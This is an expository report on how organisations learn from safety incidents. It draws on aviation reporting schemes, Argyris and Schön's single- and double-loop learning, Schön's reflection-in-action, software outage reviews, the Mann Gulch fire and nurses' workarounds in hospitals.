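# How organisations learn from safety incidents and revise their practice

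## What counts as an incident and as learning from it

An organisation learns from a safety incident when it changes how it works after something has gone wrong. Aviation and nuclear power have practised this longest. Hospitals took it up later, and AI laboratories, which had serious incidents in 2026, began more recently still. Researchers disagree about how much organisations learn from incidents, partly because they measure learning in different ways.

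A case from aviation shows why recovering from a problem is different from learning from it. A Boeing 757 leaves wake turbulence, air that spins in horizontal, tornado-like coils. Skilled pilots following 757s almost lost control even though they were keeping the prescribed distance. Reports of these events went to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme funded by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and overseen by NASA. Analysts there noticed the pattern. But as Tamuz recounts in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004), the data did not reach the FAA officials who could have acted on it, and the FAA took no corrective action until wake turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

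The crews in the early cases had recovered. Recovery returns a system to its state before the trouble, which here included a following distance that was too short. Learning would have meant setting a longer distance, or at least issuing a warning, for whichever crew came next.

Industries define "incident" and "near miss" differently, so this report needs fixed definitions. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped the limits set to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The early wake encounters were near misses, and the later accidents were incidents. A gas leak from a sealed tank is also an incident, even if the gas blows away and hurts nobody, because the barrier failed. Aviation uses "incident" differently. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) reproduces the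 International Civil Aviation Organization's wording, which has a category for occurrences "other than accidents" that affected or could have affected safety. An aviation "incident" is therefore often a near miss by this report's definition.

A corrective action is a specific change that an organisation adopts to stop an incident from recurring. Organisational learning is a broader term for a change in routines, rules, equipment or shared knowledge that results from experience and outlasts the people involved. The change need not be an improvement. Argyris and Schon, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, point out that people in organisations can learn together to respond to errors with scapegoating and deception, and to keep the important issues undiscussable. These habits meet the definition of learning because they also come from experience and outlast individuals.

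### From noticing to retention

An organisation has to take seven steps to turn an event into a lasting improvement: notice the event, contain it, investigate what happened, review what the findings mean, choose changes, check that the changes work, and retain them. Tamuz gives a similar list for reporting schemes and adds that in practice organisations skip some steps and return to others. That seems right, and the order probably matters less than whether any step is missing.

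Whether an organisation notices incidents depends heavily on whether people are willing to speak up. If it uses the same reports to find hazards and to discipline staff, staff have a good reason to keep quiet. ASRS addresses this by removing the names of pilots and airlines from reports and offering limited immunity. The FAA can still act against a pilot who has reported a possible violation, but it cannot suspend the pilot's certificate. Faults can also go unnoticed when a backup system catches them.

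Containment is necessary, but organisations can stop there without looking for the cause. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who spotted doubtful prescriptions and phoned the resident, a doctor in training, to clarify the order. They prevented errors this way and diligently recorded them. But the pharmacy gave no feedback to the residents as a group or to the people who trained them, which may have hindered efforts to find out why the errors occurred. The arrangement corrected individual prescriptions but did not make later errors less likely.

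An investigation can fail because nobody is able to carry it out. ASRS analysts sometimes call a pilot back for more detail, but they do not independently investigate reports. It can also fail when the manufacturer, airline or hospital may be liable for an accident, because the dispute over blame can obscure the factors that contributed to it. An organisation that settles on the wrong cause will fix the wrong thing, however conscientiously it makes the changes.

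How reviewers interpret findings depends on which data they can see. An airline that sees one strange event may reasonably treat it as a one-off, while ASRS, which pools reports from the whole country, can recognise it as the fifth of its kind. But because ASRS has removed the airlines' names, it cannot identify a hazard peculiar to one carrier.

In the 757 case, the process failed at the step of choosing changes, because ASRS staff could advise the FAA but had no authority to decide anything. Tamuz contrasts this with the Airline Safety Action Partnership at American Airlines, in which the pilots' union, the company's management and the FAA all sat on one committee. Pilots' reports therefore went largely to people who could remove the hazards. In response to the reports, the airline changed its training and updated procedures that pilots could misread.

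Checking whether a new rule worked is easy to neglect because introducing the rule feels like the end of the job. Without a check, nobody knows whether the rule removed the fault, did nothing, or moved the fault somewhere less visible.

The last step is to retain the lesson. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as recording lessons in a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost". Residents leave the hospital after their training, and whatever they learned from a pharmacist's phone call leaves with them. The reference article *Chris Argyris* quotes Argyris and Schön as saying that unless the lesson enters the organisation's memory, only the individual will have learned.

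### Single-loop and double-loop learning

An organisation can complete all seven steps and still change very little if it leaves alone the assumption that produced the fault. Chris Argyris, of Harvard, and Donald Schön, of MIT, centred their 1978 book *Organizational Learning* on this problem. They defined learning as the detection and correction of error. In single-loop learning, the correction lets the organisation carry on with its present policies and objectives, while in double-loop learning it changes the underlying norms, policies or objectives. According to Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*, a summary of the book, the two men had set out double-loop learning in 1974, and Argyris used both terms in a 1976 paper.

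Their standard illustration is a thermostat. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, imagines one set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, which is single-loop learning. A thermostat that could evaluate whether 68 was the right setting would be doing double-loop learning.

The pharmacy is a more realistic example. Suppose its goal is that no wrong prescription reaches a patient, and everyone assumes the way to achieve this is to catch errors at the counter. When an error slips through, the hospital could add a second checker or require a phone call for more drugs. These are single-loop corrections, and they might work well. To make a double-loop correction, the hospital would first ask why it treats bad prescribing as the pharmacy's problem. The pharmacy might then send its error records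 to the doctors who train residents, and the hospital might judge that training partly by how well residents prescribe. The hospital would then be trying to prevent residents' errors as well as catch them.

The line between single-loop and double-loop learning is less clear than the thermostat example suggests. If the FAA had promptly lengthened the required distance behind a 757, it would have changed a policy, which sounds like double-loop learning, while keeping its broader approach of separating aircraft by prescribed distances, which sounds like single-loop learning. The label depends on which objective one treats as "underlying", so the distinction is more useful for questioning a proposed fix than for classifying fixes.

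Double-loop learning is not always better. Argyris accepts that nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, because people need to get the job done within stated policies. He expects that staff will usually remove the causes of an error if they can do so without questioning the objectives or anyone's competence. The difficulty starts when the objectives are at fault, or when a person or department is going to get into trouble. His example is a large newspaper whose top managers competed destructively with one another. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure this. Argyris doubted it but helped them find the technical advice they wanted. A year later, some errors had gone, but the new system hid the more difficult ones, and the managers who had most loudly opposed working on the rivalry admitted that it was no better. Counting only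 the errors that had disappeared would have made the reform look like a success.

This is one consultant's account of one client, and he had predicted the outcome. The broader theory has a similar weakness. Argyris traced the shortage of double-loop learning to a defensive style of reasoning, in which people try to win, keep control and avoid embarrassment, and he reported finding it in almost everyone he studied. But *Chris Argyris* notes that he or his associates did the great majority of the research. The mechanism is plausible, especially for safety incidents, where careers and lawsuits may depend on what a review concludes. It is much less certain how common the mechanism is outside the organisations Argyris advised.

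### Why serious incidents are hard to learn from

Serious incidents are hard to learn from, even for a candid organisation with no one to protect, because they are rare. Ordinary learning by trial and error needs many trials, but an airline cannot crash aircraft to test its procedures, and it may go a decade without a crash to study. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), the classic treatment of this problem, examines how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of their own history.

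The causes of a single event are also hard to identify. Aircraft accidents and incidents almost always result from a series of events, each with one or more causes (National Research Council, *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft*, 1998). If investigators list a dozen unusual conditions in the hours before a crash, some contributed and others were coincidence, but with only one crash they have nothing to compare it with. ASRS analysts partly address this by searching their database after an accident for near misses that occurred under similar conditions. A condition that recurs deserves more suspicion, although one would also want to know how often it occurs on uneventful flights.

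March and colleagues suggest two broad remedies. An organisation can experience the rare event more richly, or it can simulate experience that it has not had. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) applies the first remedy to airlines. It advises them to treat the event as a detailed story rather than a single data point, break it into the many smaller events that composed it, and gather interpretations from people with different expertise. A pilot, a controller and a mechanic will each notice different things in the same event.

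However, the more interpretations an organisation collects, the harder it becomes to agree on one, and without some agreement there is no shared lesson to retain. People can also agree too easily on a story that is tidy but false. March and colleagues say organisations have to balance richer interpretation against agreement, and they caution that their methods guarantee neither valid knowledge nor better performance.

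Near misses give organisations more experience to learn from because they are far more common than accidents and can happen in periods with no accidents at all. A Georgetown University news story describes a month of surveillance data from four airports that tracked aircraft and vehicles on the ground. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway at any of the four, but at John F. Kennedy International Airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in every 18,600.

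Using near misses this way assumes that they resemble the accidents they could have become. Tamuz observes that engineers in nuclear power and chemical manufacturing have long assumed this, believing that only chance separates the two. If some kinds of accident come about differently, organisations will learn little about them from near misses. The chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* warns that many reports merely remind operators of hazards they already understand and find difficult to avoid, and that the money spent on a reporting scheme could have paid for other safety improvements.

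People also misread near misses, because a good outcome can hide a bad process. According to Sandman (2015), someone who does a risky thing and gets away with it can take this as a warning or as evidence that the thing is fairly safe. He thinks safety professionals lean towards the first reading and everybody else towards the second. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* reproduces the abstract of a study by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and make riskier decisions. Success can also make a whole organisation complacent, according to Claims Journal, as managers settle into established routines and search less for improvements. Each time a pilot recovered behind a 757, the recovery could have counted as evidence that the prescribed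 distance was adequate.

### Three measures of learning

Claims that an organisation "learned" from an incident can rest on three quite different kinds of evidence.

The weakest sign of learning is a written record of the lesson. Reports, databases and lists of recommendations are easy to produce and count, but they don't necessarily change practice. ASRS had the lesson about the 757 on file while crews kept flying at the old distance.

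Changed practice is better evidence of learning than a filed report, because it includes changes to what people are told to do, as the new training and clearer procedures did for pilots at American Airlines. Tamuz offers these as examples of what the scheme made possible, but gives no figures on whether the airline's flights became safer. A changed procedure may be based on a mistaken view of the cause, and pilots may not follow it.

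Everyone wants fewer incidents, but a reduction in serious ones is the hardest outcome to demonstrate. Suppose an organisation has a serious incident every ten years on average, at random. Even if it changes nothing, its chance of going five years without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Five years without an incident after a reform are therefore almost no evidence that the reform worked. The organisation would need about thirty such years before the chance of a run that long by luck alone fell to 5% (e^(−3)), and by then its equipment, staff and probably its business would have changed for other reasons.

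Counting near misses gives larger numbers, but the counts can mislead in either direction. A successful campaign to encourage reporting will raise the total while the danger stays the same or falls. Tamuz says that because reporting to ASRS is voluntary, a rise or fall in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety. The counts from the four airports do not have this defect, since the equipment tracked the aircraft whether or not a pilot filed a report.

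## Schön's distinction between reflection in action and reflection on action

Donald Schön, Argyris's co-author, went on to study how skilled professionals think while they work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he used "reflection-in-action" to mean rethinking what one is doing while it can still affect the outcome. Reflection-on-action is thinking back on an action after it is over. Schön's account does not divide the response to a safety incident neatly between a crew reflecting in action while the alarm sounds and a review board reflecting on action some weeks later, mainly because of how he treats time.

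Schön was arguing against a view of professional work that he called Technical Rationality, which he describes in the book's second chapter, *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*. On this view, a professional starts from an agreed end, such as health, and uses science to choose the means. Basic science yields applied science, which yields techniques for diagnosing and solving clients' problems. Practitioners apply these techniques and send problems back to researchers. Medical schools followed this order, teaching two years of basic science before clinical training.

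Schön thought this left out the hardest part, deciding what the problem is. In his example, engineers know how to build a road, but deciding which road to build involves a tangle of geography, money and politics. If the finished road unexpectedly wrecks a neighbourhood, they must again work out what the problem is. Newman, in *Teacher Learning Schön and the Language of Reflective Practice*, describes Schön as wanting a new form of knowledge for dealing with such situations, and notes that people often overlook this ambition.

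### From surprise to experiment

Skilled work mostly relies on what Schön calls knowing-in-action, a competence that people show in their actions but often cannot put into words. A nurse who reliably finds a vein on the first attempt might struggle to write instructions for it. As long as she gets the results she expects, she has little reason to think about how she does it.

When something surprises a practitioner, pleasantly or otherwise, she may brush it aside, or she may ask what is going on and what she had assumed that made it a surprise. Questioning her assumptions can lead her to set the problem differently, which Schön calls reframing. Munby's *Reflection-in-Action and Reflection-on-Action* (1989) treats reframing as central to Schön's account of how professional knowledge develops. Reframing resembles double-loop learning, except that one person can do it within a single task.

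She then tries something on the spot that fits the new framing and observes the result. Schön uses the metaphor of the situation's "back-talk" for the consequences she did not plan and now has to interpret. These may support the new framing, or they may surprise her again, in which case she repeats the process.

His fullest example is a recorded session in an architecture school. Petra, a student, is designing an elementary school for an awkward slope. Her six classrooms were too small in scale to do much with, so she has grouped them into larger L-shaped units. But she has been unable to fit the building to the contours of the land.

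Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her drawings and sketches as he talks. He reframes the problem almost at once. Petra has been looking to the site for the building's order, but the site is "screwy" and has none. He tells her to impose a geometry of her own, even an arbitrary one, which she can break open later if she needs to. Quist then sets the L-shapes parallel down the slope and works out what follows. The levels now differ by as much as five feet, enough to make nooks for children, and a gallery that had seemed minor begins to unify the plan. He did not intend either result, but he likes both and builds his next moves on them.

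The case fits the sequence imperfectly, because Petra gets stuck but Quist does the reframing, and he never seems much surprised. It does illustrate the experiment well. A laboratory scientist tries to keep her wishes out of the result, whereas Quist wants his plan to work. Schön accepts this. He argues that one move can explore the situation, test a hunch and improve the design at once, and that the practitioner stays honest by attending to consequences that his wishes can't change. The tests of success are loose: whether he can solve the problem as he has now set it, whether he likes the overall result, and whether he can keep the inquiry moving.

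Quist also has the advantage of working on paper, so the studio shows reflection-in-action under very favourable conditions. Schön calls the sketchpad a "virtual world", in which a designer can easily try a move and undo it. An operator in the middle of an incident usually has to experiment on the plant itself, where the effects of opening the wrong valve may be irreversible.

### How long action can still make a difference

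Schön limits reflection-in-action to what he calls the "action-present", the period in which action can still make a difference to the situation. He says that this period may stretch over "minutes, hours, days, or even weeks or months", depending on the practice. A lawyer may reflect in action within seconds while questioning a witness, or over several months during an antitrust case that drags on for years. A conductor can treat a single concert or a whole season as the unit of practice.

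Reflection counts as reflection in action only while it can still affect the situation, so speed alone cannot separate it from reflection on action. A driver who realises, one second after a collision, why he misjudged the gap is reflecting on action, because the collision has already happened. Chemists who spend four days working out why a sealed tank is heating up are reflecting in action for as long as they can still cool it.

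Schön's definition of the action-present leaves open whose situation counts. After a near miss behind a Boeing 757, the encounter was over for a crew that had recovered and landed, so their thinking about it was reflection-on-action. A controller, however, might have had another aircraft following another 757 within minutes. For the FAA, the prescribed distance was still in force and could be changed, so the same thought about wake turbulence would have come in time if it had reached the right officials. Schön also describes the action-present as the time during which we remain in the "same situation", but he gives no general rule for when one situation ends and the next begins. Anyone who applies his terms to an incident therefore has to specify the person and the decision first.

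If analysts can extend the situation at will, nearly any review counts as reflection-in-action, because some later decision is always still open. The term therefore stays useful only if they set the situation's boundary before asking which kind of reflection took place.

### How much of the tidy contrast is Schön's

In his 1983 book, Schön says that practitioners sometimes think back on a project "in the relative tranquility of a postmortem", and that they may also reflect while they are in the midst of it. But the book is overwhelmingly about reflection during the work, and he does not make the two kinds of reflection into a model.

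Schön draws the contrast more sharply in the sequel, *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987). There he counts pausing in the middle of a task to think about what one has done as reflection *on* action, because such thinking has no direct connection to the present action. So reflection-on-action can take place while the event is still going on. This is in tension with the earlier book, in which a doctor managing a long illness can reflect in action during the quiet intervals. The best way to reconcile the two books is probably to distinguish the kinds of reflection by whether the thinking reshapes what the person is doing now. Schön does not spell this out, though, and a doctor's thinking about a patient over the weekend could count as either kind.

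Teaching materials mostly simplify Schön's distinction. Iriss' *The reflective practitioner*, a page on professional education, credits him with identifying "two types of reflection" and describes the first as thinking on our feet. The University of Hull's *Reflective writing* guide teaches the difference as reflection during the event against reflection after it. That rule is useful to a student nurse writing an essay, but it doesn't account for a pause in the middle of a task, and Iriss' phrase "on our feet" suggests a quickness that Schön did not require. Munby was already arguing in 1989 that some people who used Schön's work seemed to have misinterpreted the two concepts.

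Yanow (2009), in *What is reflection in action*, points out that the word "reflection" implies looking back. In the paper's example, your boss appears in the office doorway with an annoyed colleague and berates you for something you never did. Afterwards you go over the events to see how the quarrel came about. This is reflection-on-action, which most people would simply call reflection. Reflection-in-action is the stranger idea and the one that needs defending, perhaps partly because of how people ordinarily use the word.

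### Does reflection-in-action happen, and could anyone tell?

In his 1995 article "Schön Shock", the education researcher Michael Eraut argued that people who have to act very fast have little time for anything that deserves to be called reflection. A teacher facing thirty children, for example, makes one decision after another, mostly by habit and intuition. Eraut also doubted that Schön's examples showed what Schön said they did. Many of them are tutorials or consultations, like Quist's with Petra, in which one expert talks to one learner and nobody has to decide within seconds. None takes place in a setting as crowded as a classroom.

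In his 1983 book, Schön considers the objection that there is no time to reflect on the firing line, and concedes that stopping to think is sometimes dangerous. He replies that many practices, such as preparing a legal brief or treating a patient, leave plenty of intervals for thought. Even in tennis, he says, skilled players learn to take a moment to plan the next shot, which improves their play.

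I do not think this fully answers Eraut. A lawyer can certainly think about a brief while working on it over several weeks, but "reflection-in-action" is then hard to distinguish from ordinary deliberation about unfinished work. The claim is interesting when the action is fast, but Schön's evidence is thinnest there. He mentions baseball pitchers who "find the groove" and jazz musicians who adjust to one another as they play. They are certainly adjusting, but it is much harder to establish whether they are also questioning their assumptions, because a practised response could look identical from outside.

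Graham Ixer, who taught social work, had a similar worry. He reported in *There's No Such Thing As Reflection* (1999) that many academics saw Schön's idea as filling the gap left when researchers abandoned positivism, the doctrine that only empirical science yields real knowledge. Social work courses required students to demonstrate that they could reflect, but the field had no settled account of what reflection was. Assessors were therefore grading something they could not reliably recognise, and a student could fail for lacking it. In *'There's no such thing as reflection' ten years on* (2010), Ixer still regarded reflection as ill defined and therefore problematic to assess, and he treated this as an ethical problem as well as a methodological one.

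The title claims more than the argument supports. Something can be present even if assessors cannot grade it fairly, as tact can. Still, the practical point applies to safety. If an incident form has a box for "reflections", staff will fill it in, and a manager reading the answers will learn who writes well about reflection, but not necessarily who noticed that an assumption was wrong.

Elizabeth Anne Kinsella reads Schön more sympathetically in a 2007 article on "embodied reflection". She stresses the influence on him of Michael Polanyi, who wrote about knowledge that people have but cannot state, and of Gilbert Ryle. Ryle argued that a person who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, rather than first thinking and then acting. If Schön meant this, then Eraut is wrong to demand a gap in which reflection could take place, since the musician's reflection is present in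 how he adjusts his playing.

Kinsella's reading makes Schön's account more coherent and is probably closer to what he had in mind, but it also makes the account harder to test. If reflection need not be a separate act of thought, an observer needs another way to tell reflective skill from merely fluent skill. One possible way is to look at whether people drop a framing when the results go against it or try harder within it. This difference is observable in principle, but the observations still have to be made.

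Ferguson (2018), in *How social workers reflect in action and when and why they don't*, notes that little social work research has examined whether and how reflection in action occurs, although professionals everywhere state it as a goal. He observed social workers during their encounters with families and found that they reflected in action on some visits but not on others, partly because they needed to protect themselves from the anxiety and emotional strain of the visit. This would be a problem for safety if it holds more widely, because serious incidents are frightening and people would reflect least when they most needed to, but one study of one profession cannot establish whether it does.

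Schön's cases show why a written procedure can stop giving guidance, since it presupposes that someone has already defined the problem. They also help explain why an expert can rescue a situation and then give a poor account of how she did it. But Schön chose practitioners he admired and did not compare them with others. He reports no series of confident reframings that turned out badly, and nobody tested Quist's school design by teaching in the building. The cases therefore cannot establish that people who reflect in action get better results than people who follow the procedure, or that reflecting afterwards improves later performance, which researchers have tested separately in studies of debriefs. They give even less support to the claim that organisations with reflective staff have fewer incidents.

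### From one practitioner to an organisation

Schön himself applied reflection in action to organisations. In a chapter on management, he describes a firm's stock of knowledge, which includes its techniques, maxims and stories about past cases. A manager who reflects in action draws on this stock and may also add to it. One of his examples is 3M's transparent tape. By his account, the company meant people to mend books with it, but customers also used it to wrap parcels, put up pictures and curl their hair. The managers treated these uses as information about possible markets and brought out versions of the tape to suit them.

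In that story, the people who interpreted the surprise could also get the product changed, which is often not the case with safety incidents. Schön observed that managers seldom reflect on their own reflection-in-action, so it stays private and others cannot learn from it. The same must be true of many pilots and nurses.

Suppose a pilot is following a 757 at the prescribed distance and his aircraft suddenly rolls. He takes it for a gust and corrects, but the aircraft rolls again. He now suspects the wake of the 757, which sinks as it trails behind, so he moves above the path the 757 flew, and the ride smooths out. In perhaps half a minute he has gone through Schön's whole sequence of reflection in action, but what he learned has not made the next crew any safer.

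For others to learn from the incident, the pilot has to record more than what he did. "Flew slightly high on approach" would be true but nearly useless. Readers need to know that the aircraft rolled at a distance that was supposed to be safe, that he first blamed a gust, and what changed his mind. He may find this difficult to explain because much of what he knew was tacit, and an orderly account written that evening may include reasoning he didn't do at the time. The aircraft's recorder can confirm that it rolled but not why he acted as he did, so investigators do well to keep the measurements separate from his recollections.

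The account then has to reach people who can compare it with others, as the ASRS analysts did, and argue with it. Sharing it exposes a weakness in Schön's tests of a good experiment. Quist could ask whether he liked the result, and in his studio that was enough. At an airport, controllers, airlines and passengers want different results. A longer gap behind each 757 means fewer landings per hour, and some of them will object to that.

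Finally, someone with authority has to decide what rule to adopt, and the pilot's improvised fix may be the wrong one. Flying high got him out of the wake, but if every crew had to do it, aircraft could come in too high and touch down further along the runway. A longer distance between aircraft might be a better rule, although the pilot could not have arranged that from the cockpit. It would also protect crews who had never heard of his encounter or reflected on wake turbulence.

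A theory of individual reflection does not explain this part of the process. An organisation can improve its practice through a rule that most of its members follow without thinking about it. It can also keep a bad rule for years despite employing thousands of reflective pilots, partly because they cope with the rule so well.

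## How fixes improvised during an incident differ from later reform

People improvise a fix during an incident to deal with the immediate problem, and design a reform afterwards to protect anyone who later faces the same hazard. For example, a pilot improvises a fix by climbing above the wake of a Boeing 757, whereas a regulator makes a reform by lengthening the required distance between aircraft.

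Some people argue that a good improvised fix removes the pressure to change anything, while others see fixes as experiments that take little effort and that reforms grow out of. Evidence supports both views, and a lot seems to depend on whether someone with the authority and time to act hears about the fix.

### What makes a fix improvised

*Organizational improvisation and organizational memory* (Moorman and Miner, 1998) defines improvisation by how close together in time people work out what to do and do it. An engineer who works out each step of a repair as she types it is improvising almost completely. She would hardly be improvising if she planned the repair on Monday and carried it out on Friday.

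On this definition, people improvise to the extent that they do their thinking on the spot, however quickly they act. A crew that runs through a memorised drill for an engine fire acts within seconds but improvises very little, because other people composed the drill years earlier. Engineers who spend all night working out a repair as they go are improvising throughout. Schön's action-present, the period in which action can still change the outcome, limits how long people have to improvise but does not determine how much they improvise.

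Moorman and Miner also propose that the results of improvising depend on the organisation's memory, which includes both its skills and its stock of facts. They suggest that improvising can in turn add to this memory by generating experiments. These proposals are theoretical. A companion study, *The convergence of planning and execution*, followed new product development over time to test hypotheses about when improvisation occurs and when it works. Organisations improvised a moderate amount, more in turbulent environments and less when they had more organisational memory, presumably because a firm with a routine has less need to invent one.

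The study also supported the traditional worry that improvisation can make new products less effective. But improvised and planned work are hard to compare fairly. If people improvise most when conditions are bad, their improvised work will tend to turn out worse even when they chose well.

### Where fixes and reforms differ

The table compares a typical improvised fix with a typical deliberate reform.

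| | Improvised fix | Deliberate reform |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop the harm, or get the work moving again | Make similar incidents rarer or less harmful |
| Information | What people on the spot can see, often without knowing the cause | Records, interviews, tests and comparison with other events |
| Scope | Usually one patient, aircraft or server | Everyone who shares the hazard |
| Authority | Whoever is there, within the discretion the job allows | Managers, manufacturers or regulators |
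| Reversibility | Varies: engineers can restart a server, but nobody can unlight a fire | Possible but slow, because training and equipment have to change back |
| Record | Memory, or a short log entry | Written rules, designs and training material |

Real cases do not always fit one column. Software outages help show why, because engineers often try several repairs in a row and log what happened. In March 2017 about twenty people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to discuss breakdowns in the companies' own systems. *Winter storm STELLA*, the report the group published as SNAFUcatchers, describes three cases in which engineers blocked or limited the damage before it became a service outage.

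In one case, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software stopped responding. The engineers deleted some stale machines, which did not help. They then killed every running machine and restarted the service, and it seemed to recover. Raising the limit on simultaneous jobs had no effect. Users then complained that their builds were not restarting, so the engineers restarted another part of the system, which seemed to work until the original alarm went off again.

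Eventually they noticed errors in the program that passed messages between parts of the service. The outside supplier that hosted the program had recently had a capacity problem in the same data centre, but assured them that its service was not at fault. They moved to a new copy of the program anyway, and the system ran normally once the new copy had cleared the backlog. The supplier never gave them feedback to confirm the cause.

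The engineers had a working system and a plausible explanation, but they had not confirmed the explanation. The supplier's problem could have cleared up at about the same time. That uncertainty hardly mattered for getting the service running, but it would have mattered a lot if they had been deciding whether to change supplier.

The move was also only partly improvised. The engineers normally made such changes with the service that had broken, but they had already chosen a fallback method for this situation.

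In another case, a local fix had a much wider effect than anyone intended. The build of a single test server failed because the available version of Apache, a web server program, was incompatible with a new application, so someone changed the build instructions to force the newest version. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes picked up the change and began installing that version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start.

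The site stayed online partly because automatic updates were broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version. A reform that updated every irregular server would have removed this protection. Nobody would design a reserve that way, but investigators should still ask what helped during an incident as well as what went wrong.

In the third case, a server took minutes to carry out simple commands. Late in the incident, the engineers traced this to Logstash, a program that was processing the server's log messages only occasionally. Messages backed up, so every command stalled while a separate tool tried to record it in the log. The company had installed the recording tool partly for audits and partly to provide timelines for incident reviews. Killing Logstash let the server finish starting up. Someone would still have to decide later whether a recording tool should be able to hold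 up the server at all, weighing the value of a complete record against the risk of another stall.

SNAFUcatchers cannot show how often improvised repairs succeed, because the companies chose the cases, all three ended reasonably well, and they were not compared with repairs that failed.

### A fix that nobody else could use

Some fixes work but help only the person who thought of them. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) analyses an example from Mann Gulch, Montana, where thirteen men died in a forest fire on 5 August 1949. His account draws on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

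Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed near what seemed to be an ordinary fire and joined a ranger who had been fighting it alone. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading them towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned them round, and they climbed a very steep slope through dry grass. The flames behind them were thirty feet high and moving at 610 feet a minute.

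Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit the grass ahead and told them to lie down on the burnt ground, where the main fire would have no fuel. He lay down in the ashes and survived, but the men all ran for the ridge, and only two of them, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, reached safety unburned.

Dodge could work out his escape fire as he lit it, but the crew had only moments to accept an idea that looked insane. Weick attributes their refusal to two things collapsing at once, the structure that would normally have led them to follow Dodge, their foreman, and their ability to make sense of what was happening. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation might be enough, which is that nobody had taught them about escape fires and running from a fire is usually sensible.

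The Forest Service's inquiry concluded that the men would have been saved if they had gone along with Dodge. That may be true, but the board knew that his fire had worked, and the men on the slope could have found out only by risking their lives.

Weick reports that firefighters later adopted the escape fire as a tactic. The reform mainly added an explanation in advance, so that firefighters could recognise an escape fire when they saw one. Other changes had little to do with Dodge's invention. Crews began carrying a backup radio, for example, because the only radio at Mann Gulch had smashed when its parachute failed to open. The Forest Service also insisted that crew safety take precedence over putting out the fire. That priority might have kept the men out of the gulch, whereas an escape fire would have helped them once they were already in danger.

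People who know a tactic may not get a chance to use it. Nineteen firefighters died at Yarnell Hill, Arizona, in 2013. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) argue that a feedback loop between the changing fire and people's actions kept people acting and cut short their efforts to make sense of the fire.

### Nurses who fixed problems and told nobody

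The best evidence that quick fixes can displace reform comes from hospitals. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. Poor staff are therefore an unlikely explanation for its findings.

They saw 194 failures. In 28, someone had carried out a task wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of the work, such as missing medication, broken equipment or a food tray unsuitable for a diabetic patient. Many of these would not count as incidents or even near misses under this report's definitions, but a missing drug can quickly lead to a near miss.

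For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift, so she took some from another unit, including several sets for her colleagues. This was kind and efficient, but it may have left the other unit short, and nobody responsible for the linen supply learned of the problem.

Tucker and Edmondson call fixing an immediate problem without addressing its cause first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause. They counted any action that drew attention to a problem as second-order, even if it led to no change, yet only 7% of the nurses' responses in their study qualified.

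One of the exceptions involved a two-year-old boy whom an intensive-care nurse had moved to the cancer ward. She left him asleep on his specialised bed, although the receiving nurse protested that intensive care would need it back. When intensive care asked for the bed, the receiving nurse could have just returned it, but she also phoned the manager there to explain what had happened, so that the manager could talk to the nurse who had made the mistake. She began the call by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

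Tucker and Edmondson give several reasons why so few nurses did this. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with failures, which left less time to find the causes. Many of the causes lay in other departments. Seven of the nine nurses interviewed on this point also said they felt gratified when they solved problems alone. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions themselves.

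Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures", and that the most experienced nurses were especially good at working round them. A hospital's most skilful staff may therefore also be the best at hiding its problems. Edmondson (2004) writes in *Learning from failure in health care* that few health care organisations learn systematically from their failures, particularly from small ones.

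The observations convincingly describe what nurses did on shift, but the causal claim that fixing problems quickly makes reform less likely is less certain. The researchers inferred it from observations and interviews, without comparing units where nurses patched more problems with similar units where they patched fewer. Overworked nurses might report few problems whether or not they had patched them. Nurses may also raise some problems days later, at a meeting the researchers did not observe.

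The nurses were also right to keep fixing things, because a patient who needs clean sheets tonight can't wait for a better supply system next month. Tucker and Edmondson include the immediate fix in second-order problem solving, and the nurse who phoned about the bed had to deal with the bed as well. In the other cases, the organisation didn't learn because nobody heard about the fix, or people heard about it and did nothing.

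### When organisations keep what they improvised

Improvised solutions sometimes last. Anne Miner, Paula Bassoff and Christine Moorman studied new product development at two firms for *Organizational Improvisation and Learning* (2001). They came to see improvisation as a special kind of short-term learning, in which people learn in real time while dealing with an unexpected problem or opportunity.

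In the long term, improvisation interfered with some of the firms' other learning, but it sometimes became one step in a process of trial and error. For that to happen, someone has to judge how the improvised action turned out and then choose to repeat it, and by that stage it is no longer improvised.

This study was small and designed to develop a theory. Product development is also more forgiving than safety, because a team that improvises a component can test it on the bench before shipping it. People also have commercial reasons to remember an idea that might sell, as 3M's managers did with their tape. A nurse who finds a good workaround for a missing drug has no such reason to spread it, and it might be better for everyone if the drug were in stock.

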